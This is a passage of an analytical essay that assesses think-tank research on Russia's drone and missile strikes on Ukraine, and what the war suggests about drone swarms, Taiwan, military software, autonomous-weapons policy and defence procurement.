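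The calculation treats all hits as equal. A Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds of explosive and a Shahed about 110, so each pound delivered costs roughly seven times as much by drone. The calculation also ignores the value of the target, and a $1 million missile may be worth the money if it saves a power station. Other omissions make the drone look worse than it is. If four of every ten drones were decoys and only armed ones got through, a hit would take six armed drones, costing $210,000, plus four cheap decoys. The calculation also leaves out the fear drones cause and the interceptors they use up, a loss that may help the missiles behind them.

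### Is Russia trying to break civilian will?

That fear is central to Jensen and Atalan's reading of the campaign as a punishment strategy, a term they take from the political scientist Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996). Punishment means hurting civilians until their government gives in. Pape found that this rarely works from the air, and that the air campaigns that did force concessions mostly worked through denial, which means destroying the enemy's ability to fight. *Drone Saturation* uses Pape's category without discussing this finding. It notes that the campaign has outlasted the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940–41, but the Blitz did not make Britain surrender.

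Russia may be trying something that seldom works, so Pape's finding doesn't refute them. They need evidence of intent, and Jensen and Jose Macias offer some in CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment* (May 2025). They reason that if Russia were using missiles to prepare for ground attacks, heavier fighting should follow heavier strikes by about three days. They used Ukraine's estimates of daily Russian casualties to measure the fighting and found no such link. Days with more than about 20 missiles preceded days with about 212 fewer Russian casualties, but the result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for drones.

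This is decent evidence that Russia does not time its missiles to support particular assaults. It doesn't show that Russia aims to terrorise civilians, because strikes on power stations, railways and arms factories could weaken the army over months without any three-day pattern. Shahed launches did rise and fall with casualties, but Jensen and Macias plausibly call that link spurious because both were increasing over time. They also write that Russia launches most Shaheds at non-military targets, but the strike dataset has no precise target locations.

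Jensen and Atalan also cite the timing of the strikes as evidence of coercion. In July 2025 Russia launched over 6,300 drones and missiles. In August, during talks with President Trump, it launched around 3,300, and the gap between major salvos stretched to 38 days. They infer that Moscow held back to avoid blame for spoiling the talks. But in late May, also during a push for talks, Russia launched about 1,000 weapons in roughly three days, and they interpret that escalation as bargaining pressure too in CSIS's *Russia Conducts Largest Air Attack on Ukraine to Date*. If both a lull and an escalation during talks count as coercion, the timing is weak evidence for it.

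Their November 2025 study with Tiersten-Nyman gives a different explanation, that Russia launches whatever its factories deliver. The correlation between monthly launches of drones and cruise missiles fell from about 0.6 in 2024 to near zero by October 2025. The two no longer rise and fall together, but the correlations don't show why.

CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (July 2026), by Welsch, Atalan, Jensen and Tiersten-Nyman, adds the missing information about location, at least by region. It counts "damage-days", the days in a month on which a region reported any damage. Between 2023 and 2025, the median rose from 2 to 12 in front-line regions and from 3 to 7 in coastal and southern ones, but only from 2 to 3 in the rear. Damage was about 20 percent more frequent in winter, when Ukrainians most need heat and power.

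The winter rise fits punishment, but the concentration near the front, ports and industry fits denial at least as well. The CSIS analysts describe both aims. Industrial regions also have more people, so the analysts can't tell whether industry or population attracts the strikes. Damage-days don't measure severity, since a broken window and a burning power station each count as one day.

The same authors concede that the strikes have neither broken Ukraine's political cohesion nor forced a quick settlement, but argue that the harm accumulates. Analysts in the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Drone Mastery Changing War's Tide* go further, judging that heavier strikes have strengthened Ukrainians' resolve. The strike data don't cover public opinion, so they can't show which view is right.

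The material harm is clearer. According to Welsch, Ukraine's generating capacity has fallen to about 12 gigawatts, from 32 after the full-scale invasion, and Russian attacks killed at least 377 civilians in July 2026. Losing electricity hurts both households and arms factories. So far the campaign has done more to weaken Ukraine's economy than to break its will, as one would expect from Pape's work.

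### A better drone, but not much AI

Russia has kept up its strikes partly by changing the Geran drone faster than Ukraine could adapt. Bondar and Errera trace the changes through wreckage, and most are ordinary engineering. Early Gerans followed a preset route using satellite navigation and inertial sensors. To resist jamming, Russia increased the satellite antenna from 4 elements to 16 by 2025. Each extra element lets the receiver cancel one more source of interference.

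In November 2023 a Geran carried a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, probably to report where air defences shot drones down. By mid-2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of this device. That summer Russia added Chinese radio modems that turn each drone into a relay for nearby drones, so an operator in Russia can watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. The heaviest warheads grew from 118 pounds to almost 230. The Geran-4, introduced in 2026 with a stronger airframe, can reach 311 miles per hour on a Chinese jet engine, about twice the speed of the propeller model. One drone got its satellite receiver only a week before it was shot down on 15 October 2025.

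Very little of this is AI. The radio modems reduce autonomy by putting a person in control of a drone that used to fly alone. Bondar and Errera mention one camera with built-in computer vision, and Welsch reports that the Geran-4 has a form of last-mile navigation, which may matter more as that drone spreads. But the share of drones getting through had already doubled by July 2025, and Jensen and Atalan attribute the change to higher flight paths, overlapping routes and staggered waves. Jensen and Macias's phrase "algorithmic war of attrition" therefore exaggerates software's role. Cheap production and constant modification drove the growth.

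### What has come of the remedies?

In *Drone Saturation*, Jensen and Atalan proposed high-energy lasers, more strikes on drone factories and launch sites, and pressure on the Chinese firms that supply parts. *The New Salvo War* added microwave weapons, more sensors, rapid-fire guns and cheap interceptors.

Cheap defences have had the most success. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes Ukraine's development of interceptor drones during 2026, and the 91 percent interception rate for slower drones suggests that the defence as a whole works well against them. Jet-powered drones have since made the defence less effective. Jensen and Atalan's recommendations of August 2026 no longer include lasers and microwaves, and concentrate on ballistic missiles and on making more Patriot interceptors in Europe. These interceptors are severely short, as the United States made 48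 PAC-3s a month in early 2025 and Russia fired 123 ballistic missiles in July 2026 alone. *Winning the Salvo Competition*, a CSIS commentary by Jensen and Tobias Oestreich from the end of August, discusses rebuilding the air and missile defence industry.

Strikes on factories seem to have helped only for a time. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation credits them with restricting Russian drone production in 2025, but by May 2026 Russia was launching more drones than ever. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia could build around 11,000 drones in August, including decoys. Ukraine also uses its long-range weapons on other targets, and nearly half of its recorded deep strikes in November 2026 were on the oil and gas industry, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026).

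Limits on Chinese parts have been the least effective. Since the Futures Lab first called for them, Russia has adopted Chinese radio modems, larger Chinese antennas and Chinese jet engines. The engines may also be a weak point. Welsch reports that Russia can't make enough of its own and that reliance on costly imports is slowing production. Ukraine finds jet drones the hardest to stop, so cutting off the supply of their engines would probably do more good than blocking any other part.

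## How far does Ukraine show what future wars will be like?

CSIS analysts draw three main lessons for other countries from the war in Ukraine: drones have changed ground combat, software will decide the next war, and defence industries must learn to adapt and produce faster. The evidence is strongest for the first, but it comes from a land war in which neither side controls the air.

### Drones and the stalled front

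The fullest CSIS statement of the first lesson is *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), an essay collection edited by Jones and Seamus Daniels. In the introduction, Eliot Cohen argues that war is now changing too quickly to count as steady evolution. Drones first appeared at the end of the First World War, and their first major use came in Lebanon in 1982. But Ukraine went from a few hundred drones to making millions a year, which Cohen calls a change in quantity that became a change in quality. He points out that vehicles can barely move near the front and that Russia's Black Sea Fleet has lost over 30 percent of its strength.

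The fleet's losses are weaker evidence of drones' effectiveness than they seem. In the same book, Jensen writes that missiles fired from land sank the landing ship *Saratov* in March 2022 and the flagship *Moskva* in April. The naval drone attack on Sevastopol came six months later.

Jensen explains the change on land through "battle networks", which link sensors, weapons and commanders so that whoever sees a target can quickly alert whoever can hit it. Constant surveillance by drones and satellites makes the battlefield "transparent", so an army that gathers its forces in one place becomes a better target.

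Jensen's main Ukrainian example is the Kursk offensive of 2024. Special forces and part of an air assault brigade first slipped through the front line and used drones and electronic warfare to map its weak points. Mobile groups then probed for gaps, and whole brigades could follow while Ukrainian jamming disrupted Russian communications. Jensen treats the operation as a blueprint for future campaigns, but also calls it a textbook case of manoeuvre warfare. It depended on secrecy. Russia would have seen the brigades coming if the battlefield had been truly transparent. Kursk suggests that an army can still mass for an attack, as it could long before drones, if it hides its intentions and the defenders are weak.

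Other parts of the book also stress continuity. Jensen argues that land remains central because other kinds of military power depend on it: aircraft need runways, navies need ports and satellites need ground stations. Tom Karako and Hannah Freeman argue that "fires", meaning artillery, missiles and the defences against them, will remain critical.

Outside sceptics such as the political scientist Stephen Biddle go further. Biddle has long argued that armies have faced ever deadlier firepower since 1914, and that results depend less on the weapons than on how well soldiers disperse, take cover and combine infantry, armour and artillery. Some recent testimony supports this view. In the CSIS paper *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) reports that artillery and mines still matter, especially when weather grounds drones. The paper draws on more than 30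 trips Buzzard made to Ukraine as head of the American and NATO commands that support its army. Bolton and Nagl (2026), in *Innovation and Adaptation*, find that each year of the war has reinforced the value of mission command, the practice of letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

Russia may also have caused part of the stalemate itself. In CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment*, Jensen and Macias write that Russia's failure to coordinate long-range strikes with ground attacks goes against its own doctrine. An army that coordinated the two better, or that controlled the air, might break through where Russia could not, but no such army has yet attacked a front defended by as many drones as Ukraine's.

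The sceptics are right that drones did not create the stalemate by themselves, as Ukraine's slow offensive of 2023 shows. But dispersal, their usual remedy, works less well against drones than against shells. When soldiers spread out, a shell aimed at the area may hit nobody. An FPV drone pilot can still pick out one soldier and follow him into a trench, or chase a supply truck many kilometres behind the front.

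### Could swarms restore the offence?

In *Achieving Breakthrough*, Dougherty (2026) starts by comparing the present front to that of 1914, when armies that had planned to keep moving were digging trenches within months, and asks how movement could return. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that more drones, used in swarms, can restore the offence if commanders have a clear concept for using them, and explores how American forces might do so in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.

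Jensen has long favoured the idea, and called himself "a shameless swarming enthusiast" in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023). CSIS's *Futures Lab* page lists the Pentagon research agency DARPA, the drone maker General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI among the lab's supporters. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

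Ukraine provides little evidence about drone swarms so far. According to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a swarm is best understood as hardware and software that let one operator control several machines. By that standard, a hundred FPV drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, and Russia's V2Us fly only in small groups. Even after a swarm destroyed the defenders it found, troops would still have to cross the kill zone and hold the ground while the other side launched drones of its own.

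Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, expects drones to favour the defender. He told a Senate hearing in April that they make war far more expensive for the attacker, according to Ynetnews' *China sees Iran war as warning*. Paparo and Jensen could both be right if swarms help an attacker break through a thinly defended line on land while cheap drones make a sea crossing harder. But the war in Ukraine has supported Paparo's view more than Jensen's.

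### What carries over to Taiwan?

Ukraine's static land front is a poor guide to a war over Taiwan. FPV drones, the typical weapon on that front, would matter mainly near the beaches, because most have far too little range to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A Chinese invasion would depend on ships, submarines, aircraft and long-range missiles, which play a much smaller part in the fighting around Pokrovsk.

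But one-way attack drones and explosive boats have enough range to matter. A ship full of Chinese troops costs far more than the drones that could sink it, so Ukraine's Black Sea campaign is probably a better guide than its land war. Mark Cancian draws modest lessons of this kind in his chapter for Jones and Daniels. He accepts that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were fought mainly on land, and recommends larger stocks of munitions, faster work on uncrewed systems and a hedge against relying on large warships.

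China will soon have the largest and most advanced drone force in the world, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. A report quoted by The Washington Times (2025) warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and lead the United States to lose a war in the Pacific. The same report says China ordered 1 million kamikaze drones in 2024, for delivery by 2026. These warnings counter the claim that drones would be irrelevant in the Pacific, but they do not show that the fighting there would resemble Ukraine's.

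### Will software decide the next war?

In CSIS's brief *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the software that coordinates drones, which they call the orchestration layer, matters more than the drones themselves. It combines sensor feeds into one picture, assigns drones their tasks and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. An FPV strike takes three to six people, so an army that wants many more strikes needs either many more crews or software that does some of their work. Ukraine's roughly 400 types of drone would also be unmanageable without software to connect them.

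Their model is Delta. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, then added functions as units asked for them, including live video, secure messaging and a way to tell friendly forces from enemy ones. Delta now takes in data from drones, satellites, microphones and allied intelligence, and civilian reports sent through a chatbot. Its developers connected it to older NATO systems only after it worked well with the new ones.

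The Pentagon took the opposite approach. It started with a plan to connect all its forces and has spent years trying to make older systems exchange data. In March 2026 it chose the Maven Smart System as the backbone of that plan, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines are each still building their own versions. Bondar and Mande want a single government-owned system that works with any manufacturer's drones. They would give the job to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that started with $225 million and had a 2027 budget request of roughly $54 billion.

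This remedy is in tension with the history of Delta, which grew from front-line soldiers' requests rather than from a central office. Bondar and Mande try to reconcile the two by proposing that the military state the problem, companies solve it, and soldiers use the software in training from the first day. But soldiers will find faults more slowly in training than in combat.

Delta also does not yet show that software can replace the crews. Ukrainian units that have Delta still need several people for each FPV strike. Its shared map helps them choose targets and avoid each other, but it does not do the crew's work. The savings that Bondar and Mande expect depend on automation that Ukraine has only partly achieved.

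Bondar and Mande's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker still. They write that the first country to build the orchestration layer will gain an advantage comparable to the first nuclear power's, which they say lasted a generation. The American monopoly lasted four years, although American superiority lasted longer. Software is probably easier to copy than a bomb, and Russia is already building a counterpart to Delta called Svod, while its drone units use another system, Glaz/Groza. Russian military theorists regard Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage, but it has not given Ukraine anything like the leverage a nuclear power has over its enemy. Bondar and Mande could reply that the full advantage will come only when such software directs truly autonomous drones, in which case the war cannot yet confirm their comparison.

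### When is software a weapon?

The brief's most specific proposal concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande want its definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

The case for this is good. If software on a server chose twenty targets and sent a simple drone to each, an official who reviewed only the drones would miss the choice of targets. Bondar and Mande acknowledge that the existing definition describes what a system does, not what it is made of. It arguably covers such software already, and their wording would mainly remove the doubt.

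However, they write that the directive would then apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is a far larger category. Ukraine's video-ranking software can lead to a kill by drawing an analyst's attention to a tank, and so can a program that schedules ammunition deliveries, though neither selects and engages targets. If the Pentagon reviewed all such programs as weapons, it would have less time for the dangerous ones.

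The narrower wording covers too little. It leaves out software that proposes targets for a person to approve, no matter how little time that person has to decide. Cohen writes that AI let Israel carry out orders of magnitude more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have. At that pace, human approval may not be much of a safeguard. A better rule might keep the narrow definition of a weapon and set separate requirements for software that recommends targets.

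A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year afterwards. The definition could therefore still change after the first update.

### Munitions and the drone industry

Jones's warnings about industry began with munitions. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (CSIS, 2023), he wrote that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week of war over Taiwan. According to Cohen, the United States in 2022 made only somewhat more 155 mm shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day, so it would have needed to make well over ten times as many to supply Ukraine alone. Buzzard was still reporting shortages of Patriots in November 2026.

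Bondar sets out her remedy, which concerns drones, in her 2025 CSIS report *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. The report draws on more than 50 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and with Americans in the military, industry and venture capital. When the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's state arms industry was corrupt and slow. The army couldn't buy FPV drones through official channels because the military's classification system had no name for them.

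Ukraine's government kept most of its old system for buying weapons and built a second one beside it. In 2023 it created a separate budget for unmanned systems, with simpler rules and a different agency in charge. Companies develop prototypes with their own money, the defence ministry tests them, and almost 700 front-line units can buy approved models directly. By 2025 this commercial market was receiving over 165 billion hryvnias (about $4 billion), nearly a third of state spending on weapons. Including local budgets and donations, its share approached half.

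Bondar argues that the United States should likewise run two purchasing systems side by side, though she concedes that Ukraine is not a "one-to-one template". Her proposal mostly complements Jones's. A country that copied only Ukraine's drone market would still run out of Patriot interceptors, and Bondar acknowledges that commercial firms could not have replaced the traditional makers of tanks, missiles and artillery in time.

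The Ukrainian model also has drawbacks. When hundreds of units choose their own equipment, the army ends up with many kinds of batteries, spare parts, controls and training. Some of Ukraine's many drone types reflect real differences in what units need, but others probably duplicate each other. Delta is therefore partly a remedy for a problem that decentralised buying made worse. Small firms also struggle to secure their own supply of parts. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu warns that Ukraine's drones still rely heavily on Chinese components and materials, and that China dominates the supply of sensors, motors, battery cells and rare earths.

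Ukraine can be roughly compared with Russia, which builds the Geran drone mainly in large state-backed plants such as Alabuga, in Tatarstan, and has modified it repeatedly while still mass-producing it. Russia also probably used about twice as many drones as Ukraine made in 2024, though partly because of its larger economy and Chinese suppliers. The Russian system is not purely centralised, since volunteers developed the first Molniyas and soldiers' needs shaped Glaz/Groza. Ukraine's approach is evidently a good way to innovate quickly, but Russia's record suggests that a country can combine central production with ideas from the front.

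### What can a country at peace copy?

Bondar calls Ukraine a rare "real-world laboratory". Buzzard objects to that description because Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and writes that peacetime armies cannot replicate Ukraine's urgency. The two still agree on much of the policy. Buzzard wants Western forces to test equipment with Ukraine, use its battlefield data and build lasting relationships with its soldiers and companies.

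Separate budgets and simpler purchasing rules should transfer fairly well, because a legislature can create them without a war. American combat units could also receive money to buy drones directly, which they generally cannot do now. It would be harder to get American companies to pay for their own research as Ukrainian ones do. A Ukrainian manufacturer can expect large orders within months if its drone works, whereas an American one may wait years for a contract. The Pentagon would probably have to guarantee purchases or pay for more of the early work.

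A peacetime army also has to decide what to store. Artillery shells remain useful for many years, so Jones's case for larger stocks is straightforward, but a drone bought today may have a radio that the enemy can jam next year. It makes more sense to buy enough drones for training and the first weeks of a war, and to spend the rest of the money on factories, parts and designs that engineers can change quickly.

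### What has China learned?

China is the most important test of whether a country can learn from the war without fighting in it. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, argue that China uses the war as a military laboratory. They trace how quickly Chinese analysts identify new methods and how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) turns them into training, purchases, hardware and unit changes. According to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), China's effort is the most systematic of any outside power but is limited because China is not fighting.

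Some analysts think China and other American adversaries are learning more from the war in Ukraine than the West is. According to the Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, while Western armies have been slow to adopt them. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War are more doubtful about China. Their *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) judges that China's earlier investments in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones are probably skewing the lessons it draws.

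Chinese commentary on this year's war in Iran fits that suspicion. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that PLA scholars concluded the war confirmed China was already on the right track. Two of them described a shift from confrontation between forces to "systems competition", which closely resembles Jensen's account of battle networks. Jensen and the PLA may both have understood modern war correctly, but each had favoured swarms and networks for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between former sceptics would be.

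China has an industrial advantage whether or not its analysts are right. According to *Authoritarian Learning*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Russia and China have divided the labour, with Russia contributing battlefield experience and China contributing industrial capacity. Ukraine also buys Chinese parts, so Chinese factories already supply both sides of the war.
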